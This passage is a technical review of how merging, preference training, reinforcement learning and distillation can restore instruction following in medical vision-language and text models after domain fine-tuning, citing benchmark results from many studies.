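A shared origin matters because two networks can do the same job with their internal units in a different order. Suppose unit 1 of one model responds to fluid and unit 2 to fractures, and the other model has the reverse. Averaging their weights produces two units that each respond weakly to both. Models fine-tuned from the same starting weights usually keep their units in the same order. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, merging works when the models also stay in the same "loss basin", a region of weights where the loss remains fairly low along the line between them.

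Merging can fail when one of the models has been heavily fine-tuned. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) merged PaliGemma-3B, a general vision-language model, with a version that other researchers had trained to control a robot. PaliGemma answered 53.8% of general image questions correctly, and the robot version answered 9.9%. The robot version completed 70% to 88% of tasks across three test suites. An equal linear mix of the two models' weights answered 21.7% of the questions correctly and completed no robot tasks. Even a mix with 90% of the robot version completed only 5% to 17% of the tasks.

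A single coefficient was too crude in this case, so Aissi and colleagues split the change in each weight matrix into independent directions and learned a separate coefficient for each. When they applied this method to a second robot model, the merged model answered 48.7% of the image questions and completed 88% to 93% of the tasks. The result fits Palit and colleagues' finding that a few directions in a weight update can cause much of the damage. However, this version of merging needs data and some training, because it learns the coefficients by gradient descent on captions and robot demonstrations.

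### GatorTronLlama and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

The most detailed medical test of merging used text-only models. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) merged their clinical model, GatorTronLlama, with Meta's chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had built GatorTronLlama by further pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on 282 billion tokens of medical literature, guidelines and hospital notes. They merged the two models by linear interpolation and by SLERP, varying the interpolation weight in steps of 0.1.

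GatorTronLlama averaged 69.0% on a set of medical knowledge tests, and Llama Instruct 68.5%. On IFEval, the test of verifiable constraints, GatorTronLlama scored 22.4 and Llama Instruct 52.5. A SLERP merge of the two with $\alpha = 0.7$ scored 51.7 on IFEval and 69.7% on the medical tests. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the medical average was 70.4%, higher than either parent's.

The merge thus closed 97% of the gap in instruction following without lowering medical scores. But the parent models differed by only half a point on the medical tests, so there was little medical advantage to lose. Lyu and colleagues also chose the best merges using the same tests whose scores they report, which tends to inflate those scores. GatorTronLlama came from the pretrained Llama, which was not a chat model, so the merge gave it a new ability. The experiment therefore does not measure how well merging repairs an ability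 that fine-tuning has damaged.

Merging also took little computing time. Making nine merged models took 40 minutes on one processor, while instruction-tuning GatorTronLlama on 409,593 medical examples took over 18 hours on the same kind of processor.

The team then fine-tuned each model for 15 passes on five text tasks. Each score below, on a scale of 0 to 100, is the average of six measures of similarity between the model's text and a reference text.

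| Text-only model before further tuning | Hospital stay summary | Full note from a consultation | One note section from a dialogue | Problem list | X-ray impression from findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTronLlama | 26.4 | 36.9 | 45.1 | 33.1 | 63.5 |
| GatorTronLlama, instruction-tuned | 28.2 | 39.3 | 45.5 | 33.9 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.1 | 36.7 | 44.4 | 33.1 | 63.4 |
| Linear merge, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 27.3 | 38.8 | 43.9 | 31.5 | 63.5 |
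| SLERP merge, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 29.5 | 41.0 | 45.9 | 35.6 | 64.7 |

On all five tasks, the SLERP merge was the best starting point and the linear merge was worse than the instruction-tuned clinical model. Merging therefore does not always give a better starting point than instruction tuning. Because the two merges used different coefficients, it is unclear whether SLERP itself made the difference.

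The SLERP merge had a larger advantage over GatorTronLlama when there were few training examples. On X-ray impressions, it scored 47.8 after training on eight examples, compared with 45.0 for GatorTronLlama, and it needed 64 examples to match GatorTronLlama's score with 256. On problem lists, 64 examples were enough to match GatorTronLlama's result with 512.

These scores measure overlap with reference texts and are weak evidence of instruction following. Lyu and colleagues do not report IFEval scores after the further tuning. Fifteen passes over one kind of clinical text could easily undo the instruction following that merging restored, so a developer who needs both clinical performance and instruction following should merge after all tuning is done, or test instruction following again after the further tuning.

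Some public medical models already include such a merge. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) describes merging text-only medical models with the official chat models of the same families to improve general instruction following. The team used DARE-TIES, which drops a random part of each task vector, scales up the rest and resolves conflicts between changes with opposite signs. The merge does not seem to have transferred all of the chat model's behavior. In tests by Tanwar and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta almost never put its reasoning in the requested tags, although the official Qwen chat model nearly always did.

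### German medical models merged with their originals

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues came closer to testing a repair in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026). They continued pretraining three text-only chat models on 7.3 million German medical web documents, then merged each one with its original chat model.

The team merged the models using SLERP, with coefficients that varied by layer and block type. In the attention blocks, the original chat model's share fell unevenly from 1 in the first layer to 0 in the last. In the feed-forward blocks it rose from 0 to 1, and for all other weights it was 0.5. They took this schedule from earlier work on materials science and did not tune it for medicine.

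| Text-only model | German medical tests, %: original → pretrained further → merged | German school mathematics, %: original → pretrained further → merged |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 49.7 → 56.3 → 56.5 | 11.2 → 11.6 → 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.1 → 64.9 → 65.3 | 58.2 → 63.4 → 66.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 71.9 → 73.5 → 74.9 | 65.0 → 53.8 → 56.9 |

Merging kept the medical gains, and the small further increases in medical scores are within the margin of error. The clearest damage in the table is to the largest model's mathematics score, which fell by 11.2 points. Merging recovered only 3.1 of those points.

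To test conversational ability, Doll and colleagues had an LLM judge compare models' answers to German medical questions. The merged Qwen model won 66% of comparisons with the original Qwen. Against the original 24B Mistral, the merged Qwen won 31% and the original Qwen won 9%. At the 24B size, however, the original chat model beat the merged one.

A second judge looked for specific faults in 216 answers from each model. The merged 7B Mistral mixed languages in 207 answers, up from 12 for the original model, and made typing errors in 125, up from 85. The Qwen model did not start mixing languages, and its typing errors fell from 118 to 41. Both merged 7B models left out less but were more long-winded.

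Doll and colleagues conclude that merging restored instruction following, but they did not run their chat tests on the models before merging. Their results therefore don't show how much ability the pretraining removed, how much the merge restored, or whether the language mixing came from the pretraining or the merge.

### Which parts of a vision-language model to merge

A medical vision-language model has the same parts as the general vision-language model it started from, so a developer can merge all of them. A text-only chat model has no image encoder or projector, so only its language model weights can be merged with those of the medical model. *VisCodex* (2025) therefore merges only the language models when combining a general vision-language model with a text-only coding model, and leaves the encoder and projector unchanged. *Can MLLMs Absorb Math Reasoning Abilities from LLMs as Free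 Lunch?* (2025) does the same for mathematics. When both parents have a projector, fine-tuning may have changed it too, so *The Projector Forgets Too* (2026) proposes merging it along with the language model's updates.

Putting the original language model straight back while keeping the trained encoder and projector can sharply reduce accuracy on questions about images, though it may seem simpler. Yu and Ananiadou (2025) tested this "hard-merge" on two general vision-language models in *Locate-then-Merge*. In the one built from Mistral-7B, accuracy fell from 64.8% to 3.4% on questions about everyday images and from 55.8% to zero on illustrated science questions. Some replies stated that the model could not see the image, and others gave an answer that was not among the options.

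This happens because visual training adjusted the language model and the projector together. The projector produces image tokens that suit the adjusted language model, and the original model has never processed such tokens. Restoring the original model would be harmless if the language model had stayed frozen throughout, as in Kang and colleagues' instruction-free tuning, but then it would not have lost its conversational ability.

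If a medical model started from a general vision-language model, the original language weights were already trained to use image tokens. Restoring them should do less damage if medical training barely changed the encoder and projector. But a full replacement would still remove any medical knowledge the language model had learned.

### How much of the original to restore

Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of partial merging in *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*. They gradually merged the text-only Mistral chat model back into the language model of LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, a general vision-language model. They merged only the weights that differed most between the two language models. The table shows accuracy in percent.

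| Merge weight of the original language model | School mathematics (text) | Science questions (text) | Everyday images (GQA) | Photographs by blind people (VizWiz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8 | 78.2 | 55.1 | 51.3 |
| 0.05 | 40.0 | 81.1 | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| 0.1 | 43.1 | 82.8 | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| 0.5 | 40.8 | 82.7 | 14.1 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 38.9 | 81.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

A weight of 0.1 brought both text scores above those of the original Mistral (39.5 and 81.3), but a weight of 0.5 ruined the model's use of images. At 0.1, scores rose on three of the five image tests and fell on the other two. Ratzlaff and colleagues suggest that the gains came because image tasks also need language skills. The merged model may also have given its answers more often in the form the scoring program expected, since a 13-point gain on VizWiz from such a small change seems too large for better vision alone.

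(Anyone reimplementing the method should check the sign. The printed formula adds the image-trained weights minus the original ones, which would move the model away from the original. The description and the results fit the opposite direction.)

Yu and Ananiadou tried to choose more carefully which changes to keep. They observed that visual training changes a small number of neurons far more than the rest. They suspected that these neurons hold the new visual skill, while many small changes elsewhere damage language. Their method, Neuron-Fusion, has these steps:

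1. Add up the absolute changes in each neuron's weights, $C(i) = \sum_j |\Delta_{i,j}|$, where $\Delta_{i,j}$ is the change in weight $j$ of neuron $i$. Mark the neurons with the highest totals.
2. Keep only a fraction of the individual changes, for example the largest 20%, and reset all other weights to their original values.
3. Repair the marked neurons, either by putting back all their changes or by enlarging the surviving ones until their total is $C(i)$ again.

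Suppose training changed a marked neuron's four weights by 0.4, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, whose absolute values total 1.0. If only the first two changes are kept, the total falls to 0.7. The third step either restores the other two changes or multiplies the remaining two by 1/0.7, giving 0.57 and −0.43.

The next table shows average accuracy in percent on seven text tests and six image tests. The Neuron-Fusion version is the one with the best overall average for each model.

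| General vision-language model | Llama 3 version: text | Llama 3 version: images | Mistral version: text | Mistral version: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before merging | 57.1 | 64.8 | 55.4 | 63.1 |
| Original language model put back | 62.9 | 48.6 | 56.9 | 32.5 |
| Scaled task vector | 61.4 | 63.9 | 56.9 | 63.2 |
| Neuron-Fusion | 61.9 | 63.9 | 57.8 | 62.7 |

Neuron-Fusion recovered most of the lost text accuracy in the Llama 3 version and kept nearly all the image accuracy. But for each model, its average over text and images was only about a quarter of a point higher than the average from scaling the whole task vector by a single coefficient. A developer can reasonably try the single coefficient first.

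The averages also hide a decline in the Llama 3 version, whose accuracy on everyday images fell from 66.0% to 59.8% with the scaled task vector and to 58.2% with Neuron-Fusion. The text tests covered reading, common sense, science and mathematics, but not conversation.

The evidence on medical vision-language models comes from merging specialists with each other. In *Model Merging for Medical LVLMs*, Mou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained eight LoRA specialists, one for each kind of medical image, and combined them into a single model. They did this with two small general models as bases. Plain task-vector merging kept an average of 75% of the specialists' accuracy on one base and 66% on the other. Taking each LoRA parameter from the specialist in which it stood out most kept 91% and 85%. Mou and colleagues did not merge a specialist with the original chat model or test conversation. Merging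 eight specialists is also harder than merging two models, because each specialist's changes can interfere with those of the other seven.

### MOFT: merging two medical training runs

*MOFT* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) merges two medical versions of the same vision-language model. Its starting point is that ordinary words far outnumber medical terms in the training answers, so the supervised loss depends mostly on the ordinary words.

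The team trains one copy of the model with the usual loss, to learn fluent wording, and another with a loss that weights medical terms 2.5 times as heavily. Medical terms make up about 11.6% of the tokens in an answer, according to Hugging Face's *MOFT-Lingshu-7B* model card, so the heavier weighting raises their share of the total weight to about 25%. The team then interpolates linearly between the two copies and gets the best results with a coefficient of about 0.5.

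On the team's own test of questions about medical images, Lingshu-7B scored 54.3% before this training, 63.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 65.5% with MOFT. MOFT also outscored ordinary fine-tuning by 2.4 points for MedGemma-4B and 1.9 points for Qwen3VL-4B.

All these scores measure medical accuracy. "Fluency" here means learning the wording of the medical answers, and both copies train on the same medical data. The merge does not include the original chat model. Lingshu-7B had also lost much of its format compliance before MOFT began, and the method is not designed to restore it. A developer could add the original chat model as a third parent, but the MOFT results do not show how well that would work.

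### Choosing the merge coefficient

The best coefficient varied widely in these experiments. About 0.1 worked for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, and 0.4 to 0.7 for GatorTronLlama, so each pair of models needs its own search:

1. Set aside medical and conversational tests that neither training run used. For an image assistant, the medical tests should include images, and the conversational ones should include formatting rules and follow-up questions about images. Divide each test into one part for choosing $\alpha$ and another for the final check.
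2. Score both parents. Then run the merging program with $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ and confirm that it reproduces their scores. A difference means there is an error in the files or settings.
3. Decide on the lowest acceptable medical score before looking at any merged model.
4. Test $\alpha$ at 0.05 and at every tenth from 0.1 to 0.9. Among the merges with an acceptable medical score, choose the one with the best conversational score.
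5. Read a sample of its full replies, then run the final check once.

If $M(\alpha)$ is the medical score, $M_{\min}$ the lowest acceptable value and $C(\alpha)$ the conversational score, the fourth step chooses

$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_{\alpha:\; M(\alpha)\,\ge\, M_{\min}} C(\alpha)$$

Small differences in score should not decide the choice of $\alpha$. On 500 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about two points, and the best score among ten merges will be slightly inflated by chance. A value of $\alpha$ whose neighbours also score well is safer than one whose neighbours score much lower.

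If no single coefficient is good enough, the developer can try separate ones for the attention blocks, the feed-forward blocks and the projector. Each extra coefficient multiplies the number of possible merges, so the developer needs larger test sets to avoid picking a merge that scored well by chance.

### Signs of a bad merge

A merge has most clearly failed when the merged model scores below both the medical model and the original on the same test. Its weights are probably in a region of high loss between the two, and a slightly different $\alpha$ may not help. It is better to merge an earlier checkpoint of the medical model, which should be closer to the original.

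Image scores can collapse even when text scores are excellent, as happened when Ratzlaff and colleagues used a merge weight of 0.5. Replies stating that no image is visible, or naming an option that the question did not offer, suggest that the language model no longer fits the projector. In that case, the first thing to try is lowering $\alpha$ for the language model.

Other faults show up only in complete replies. *RAIN-Merging* (2026), which merges text-only reasoning models with chat models, describes merged models that fail to produce the marker that ends their reasoning. The reasoning can then run into the answer and exceed a length limit. A multiple-choice test scored on a single letter would miss both this fault and the language mixing in the merged German Mistral model.

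A merge can also fail without producing strange output. If the original chat model's share is too large, the merged model replies fluently and in the requested format but leaves out findings that the medical model would have reported. In the invented case of the woman with pneumonia, it might explain the infection to her clearly but not mention the fluid beside her lung.

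## Restoring conversation with preference training, reinforcement learning and distillation

If no merge works well enough, a developer can train the medical model further, this time on how it replies. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and in distillation a second model, the teacher, grades them token by token. Most of the evidence on whether these methods restore or protect conversational ability comes from general models, and much of it from text-only ones.

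### Direct preference optimization

In direct preference optimization (DPO), each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. With a smaller $\beta$, the model must move further from the reference for the same reduction in loss.

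The formula comes from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Under a reward $r$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. The reward therefore equals $\beta \log(p/p_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Comparing two answers cancels that term, so DPO doesn't need a separate reward model.

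At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely. The expression in brackets is then 0.46, and the loss falls to 0.49.

In the invented case of the woman with pneumonia, the prompt might be a request for a two-sentence explanation that she can understand. The preferred answer gives one, and the rejected answer is a terse report of the same findings, so the model learns only the manner of answering from the pair.

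### Repairing LLaVA with 5,084 prompts

*Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models* (Li, Lin and Pei, 2024) tested this repair on LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older general vision-language model. Its underlying language model, Vicuna, scored 6.57 on the text-only chat test MT-Bench. Visual training lowered the score to 5.99, even though LLaVA's training data included about 40,000 text conversations.

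The team collected 5,084 prompts about scientific graphs and other images, including some about objects that were not in the image. LLaVA wrote four answers to each prompt, and Google's Gemini rated them for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The answer with the highest total score became the preferred one. The rejected answer had to score at least two points lower, which excluded pairs of similar quality.

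The table compares DPO with other ways of using the same prompts. It also includes LLaVA-RLHF, an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning on a larger dataset. AlpacaEval is a second text-only chat test. LLaVA-Bench and MM-Bench both ask questions about images, open-ended in LLaVA-Bench and multiple-choice in MM-Bench.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
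| Vicuna (text-only) | 6.57 | 81.4 | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5.99 | 79.3 | 73.1 | 67.4 |
| Supervised, Gemini's answers | 5.01 | 50.2 | 63.7 | 65.4 |
| Supervised, LLaVA's own best answers | 6.22 | 74.9 | 70.6 | 67.6 |
| DPO | 6.73 | 86.4 | 79.1 | 66.8 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 6.18 | 81.0 | 76.8 | 60.1 |

DPO raised both text scores above Vicuna's and lowered the MM-Bench score by only 0.6 points. When the team added a random photograph to every MT-Bench prompt, the DPO version scored 6.63, compared with 5.92 for LLaVA.

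The two supervised versions used the same prompts and training settings, so comparing them shows how much the source of the answers matters. Training on Gemini's answers lowered the MT-Bench score by almost a point, while training on LLaVA's own best answers raised it slightly. The comparison between DPO and supervised training is less fair, because the supervised versions had a learning rate eight times as high.

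Li and colleagues also swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some of the pairs. When they swapped half of the pairs at random, the data contained no information about which answers were better, yet the model still scored 6.26. About a third of DPO's gain may therefore have come from something other than the preferences, such as chance, since the team ran each test only once.

The experiment is good evidence that a small preference dataset can repair chat ability after visual training. But it included no medical data, so it does not show whether a medical model would still report the same findings after the repair.

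### Why on-policy training may change a model less

Supervised fine-tuning uses reference answers from a fixed dataset. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely:

$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The advantage $A$ is positive for answers with above-average rewards and negative for the rest. GRPO, the most common version in the studies below, calculates the average over a group of answers to the same prompt.

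Suppose a chat model is asked whether an X-ray shows a pleural effusion, and it does. The model gives a correct full sentence 45% of the time, a correct "Yes" 5% of the time and a wrong answer 50% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness can double the probability of both correct answers, to 90% and 10%. Supervised training on one-word answers instead pushes "Yes" towards 100%. Both models are then always right, but their KL divergences from the original are very different:

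$$0.9\log\frac{0.90}{0.45} + 0.1\log\frac{0.10}{0.05} \approx 0.69, \qquad \log\frac{1}{0.05} \approx 3.0$$

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proved that, in a simplified setting, this kind of reinforcement learning finds the solution closest to the starting model among those that perform the task perfectly. They also trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only general model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. Reinforcement learning improved the model on the new task and left its performance on six general tests, including IFEval, nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but caused substantial forgetting. Of the six tests, only IFEval measures instruction following, so the result mostly concerns knowledge, reasoning and programming.

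KL divergence from the original model, measured on prompts from the new task, was the best predictor of forgetting. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image classifier, where measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58%. A developer can calculate this divergence on medical prompts during training, without any chat data, as an early warning of forgetting.

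Reinforcement learning may not be essential. In the classifier, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the labels were chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model's outputs. On the chemistry task, training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO. SimPO, a form of preference training, used answers from outside sources and caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. DPO on pairs written by radiologists or another model may therefore protect conversation less well than in Li, Lin and Pei's work, which used LLaVA's own answers. But SimPO lacks the reference model that DPO uses, so its result may not apply fully to DPO.

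The supervised versions in *RL's Razor* were trained at learning rates of at least $10^{-5}$, ten times the rate that prevented most forgetting in the vision-language experiments described earlier. A lower rate might have narrowed the gap.

### Later tests of the explanation

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning in language models. In its simplified analysis, however, supervised fine-tuning can cause less forgetting if the starting model has essentially one kind of answer. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows that in a simple classifier, even correct training examples can cause forgetting if the model also learns their style. A model trained on radiology reports may learn their style too.

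Reinforcement learning protects old behaviour only under certain conditions. The theoretical analysis in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) assumes that the model trains towards a target that still includes the old behaviour. Rewarding only medical accuracy does not guarantee such a target. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that general text models can lose the ability to solve some problems during reinforcement learning, and that replaying their earlier successful answers reduces this forgetting.

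The order of training also matters. In *ViSurf* (2025), a general vision-language model got worse at questions about charts and documents after supervised fine-tuning, whether or not reinforcement learning followed. Many medical recipes use both stages in that order, so developers should not count on reinforcement learning to repair the damage from supervised fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning also requires a model to produce good answers occasionally, so that there is something to reward. *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning mainly makes medical vision-language models more reliable at giving answers they could already produce, while supervised fine-tuning extends the range of answers. A model trained on one-word answers, like the one in the earlier toy example, would almost never produce a full explanation to reward. The developer would first need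 a merge or a short round of supervised training on varied answers.

### DoctorAgent-RL and HuatuoGPT-o1

The most encouraging medical result comes from DoctorAgent-RL, a text-only model that questions patients before making a diagnosis. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built it from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They first fine-tuned the model on 1,000 consultations, then trained it with GRPO in conversations with a patient simulated by another language model. The reward covered the accuracy of the diagnosis and recommendations, compliance with the consultation rules and the usefulness of the questions. Each question earned one point if the simulated patient answered it normally and lost two if the patient refused to answer.

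The model scored 53.9% on the team's own consultation test. Removing reinforcement learning lowered its score by 6.5 points, and removing the supervised stage lowered it by 5.5 points. In conversations with 20 real patients, its diagnosis exactly matched the reference 70% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can itself make conversation rigid. In one experiment, every training consultation had the same turn limit, and the model kept to that limit in testing even when the instructions gave a different one. Varying the limit at random during training solved the problem.

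Feng and colleagues also conclude that DoctorAgent-RL "fully preserves" the general conversational skills of its original chat model. They describe HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, another text-only medical model trained by reinforcement learning, as over-tuned, with rigid, template-like answers and severely degraded general conversation. Both judgements are qualitative, based on evaluators' conversations with the models covering medical, travel-planning and role-playing tasks. The published illustration compares the two models on one medical and one travel task. They give no general chat scores for DoctorAgent-RL before and after training, and did not compare HuatuoGPT-o1 with its original chat model.

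In a blinded review of 100 consultations, DoctorAgent-RL got the highest ratings for diagnosis, question quality and information gathered. It also scored 22.3% on HealthBench, a substantial improvement over its original chat model. These results measure medical conversation, so they support the claim that it consults well, but not that it kept all its general skills. Both models went through reinforcement learning, so the contrast between them suggests that the method alone does not guarantee flexible conversation.

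### When the reward is a benchmark

In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the reward covers only diagnostic labels. They trained MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model, to list the findings on chest X-rays, first on 2,000 examples with reasoning written by Gemini, then with GRPO on 1,000 more.

In the simpler of their two reward schemes, an answer scored zero unless it contained one block of reasoning followed by one block of findings. If it did, the reward was the overlap between the predicted and correct labels, minus a penalty if the answer was too short. The team tested the model on X-rays from two other collections. CheXpert uses the same labels as the training data, while the NIH collection follows a different labelling method. The scores are F1 averages over the findings, from 0 to 1.

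| Test collection | MedGemma-4B | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.362 | 0.282 | 0.346 |
| NIH | 0.243 | 0.299 | 0.243 |

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss on CheXpert but erased the gain on NIH. After both stages, the model was no better than the original on either collection. Berger and colleagues conclude that the model had learned one collection's labelling conventions from the reward, and that careful supervised fine-tuning may be a safer choice for hospitals. Each test used only about 500 images, so scores for rare findings are uncertain. But NVIDIA's much better-resourced NV-Reason-CXR-3B showed a similar pattern, scoring 0.755 on CheXpert and 0.297 on NIH.

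Berger and colleagues did not test conversation, but their reward schemes could easily damage it. The first gives no credit to a helpful reply in any other format, and the second deducts points for text outside the two blocks. In early runs, the model began to repeat itself and its performance fell quickly. The team prevented this by limiting the size of each update and adding a KL penalty that kept the model close to its supervised version. That penalty cannot restore conversational ability that supervised fine-tuning has already damaged. Restoring it would require using the original chat model as the reference.

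### Using the original chat model as teacher

On-policy distillation needs no reward function or reference answers. The medical model replies to a prompt, and the original chat model calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token of that reply. The advantage of a token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log p_{\text{chat}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. On average, this reduces the KL divergence between the medical model and its teacher. In the toy example, the medical model has a 74% probability of ending its answer after one word, compared with 5% for the original model. The advantage of the end marker is therefore $\log(0.05/0.74) \approx -2.7$, so training strongly favours continuing. A reward for the whole reply would show only that it was poor,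 not where it went wrong.

The main demonstration is Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), which used Qwen3-8B, a text-only general model. The company trained the model on internal documents, either alone or mixed with chat replies Qwen3-8B had written. It then distilled the original Qwen3-8B into the trained model, using general chat prompts.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Questions about the documents, % correct | IFEval, % |
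|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same mix, then distillation | 41 | 83 |

Distillation recovered four of the six points that the mixed version had lost on IFEval. It also raised the score on the documents, although the prompts were unrelated to them. The model may have already learned some of the new knowledge but had trouble using it until it followed instructions better. The published results do not include distillation of the version that had fallen to 45%, so they are evidence only that distillation can repair mild damage.

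Neither replay nor LoRA fully protected instruction following in these experiments. No mix of documents and chat kept the original IFEval score. Even supervised training of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on its own samples lowered its score. Thinking Machines suggests that each small batch differs slightly from the model's average behaviour, so the model drifts and the samples gradually stop matching what it would generate. The lower score seems to conflict with Ding and Wang's finding that self-generated data preserved IFEval performance, but they used a very low learning rate.

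The same repair did less well in an independent test. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning on new tasks, one of which was answering medical questions. It restored only part of the lost performance on six general tests, including IFEval.

The choice of prompts is critical for a medical image assistant, because the teacher, the original chat model, is weaker at medicine than the student. Suppose that for one X-ray, the medical model correctly gives the word "effusion" a probability of 90% and the chat model gives it 10%. The advantage is −2.2, so distillation on that X-ray would train the medical model to leave out the finding. General conversations and questions about everyday images are safer prompts, but the developer should still check medical accuracy throughout.

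A developer could add a second teacher, using a frozen copy of the medical model for X-rays and the original chat model for everything else. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teachers, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). No study described here has tested this two-teacher combination for medical images.

A stronger general model may be a worse teacher than the original chat model. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, find that distillation works only if the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher has something new to offer, which a higher benchmark score does not guarantee. The original chat model probably meets both conditions when the aim is to restore its own habits.

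### A teacher that sees the reference answer

Self-distillation can replace supervised fine-tuning from the start, so that there is less to repair. In the method of Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, the same model plays both roles. The student sees only the question $x$, while the teacher also sees a reference answer $c$ and an instruction to respond in its own way. The student writes a reply, and training reduces the divergence between the two:

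$$L(\theta) = \text{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so they follow its progress but change more smoothly. On a tool-use task, the teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained directly on the reference answers. The teacher solved every training example, so it could provide correct answers while staying closer to the original model's style.

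Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method on text-only models. It was the only one in their comparison that improved performance on new tasks without a significant loss on the general tests. In a separate experiment, they trained the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers that contained no reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its medical accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its average response from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened the average response less, to 4,180 tokens. This experiment did not test conversation.

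*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found a similar benefit in programming, again with a general text-only model. On-policy self-distillation balanced new skill and retained ability better than GRPO did, in tests that included IFEval and a chat benchmark. Supervised training on the teacher's answers caused more forgetting, so training on the student's own replies seems to matter as well as the teacher's style.

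The method depends on how well the model can use an example in its prompt. On chemistry questions, the method did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3B model, but four points better with a 7B model and seven points better with a 14B model. A model whose medical training has already weakened its ability to use examples would be a poor teacher.

Students can also copy phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text". Leaving the first few tokens of each reply out of the loss mostly prevented this. The problem could be more serious in radiology. If the teacher sees a report stating that an effusion has grown since last week, the student may learn to describe changes that a single image cannot show. Developers should remove such comparisons from the reports before the teacher sees them.

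### Cost, data and medical accuracy

The methods suit different situations, depending mainly on what data the developer has.

| Method | Data needed | Computation | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs of answers, ideally from the medical model | Low once the pairs exist | People or a judge can tell good replies from bad ones |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts and a reliable reward | High, with several answers per prompt | A program can check the result, such as a JSON format |
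| Distillation from the original chat model | General prompts | Moderate, with one reply and one teacher pass | The original conversed well and its weights are available |
| Self-distillation | Medical prompts with reference answers | About 2.5 times the computation and 4 times the training time of supervised fine-tuning | Medical training has not started and the model is large enough |

The Qwen team reported that on-policy distillation gave better results on mathematics than reinforcement learning, and took 1,800 processor-hours compared with 17,920. Repairing conversation should take much less processor time with either method, but the published results do not compare the two on medical models.

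Preference training and reinforcement learning can also reward pleasant answers over correct ones. Suppose a judge gives up to ten points each for medical content and style. A terse answer that mentions both the pneumonia and the effusion gets 10 and 3, while a clear, friendly answer that leaves out the effusion gets 6 and 9. The second answer has the higher total, 15 to 13, so training on the total would teach the model to omit the effusion.

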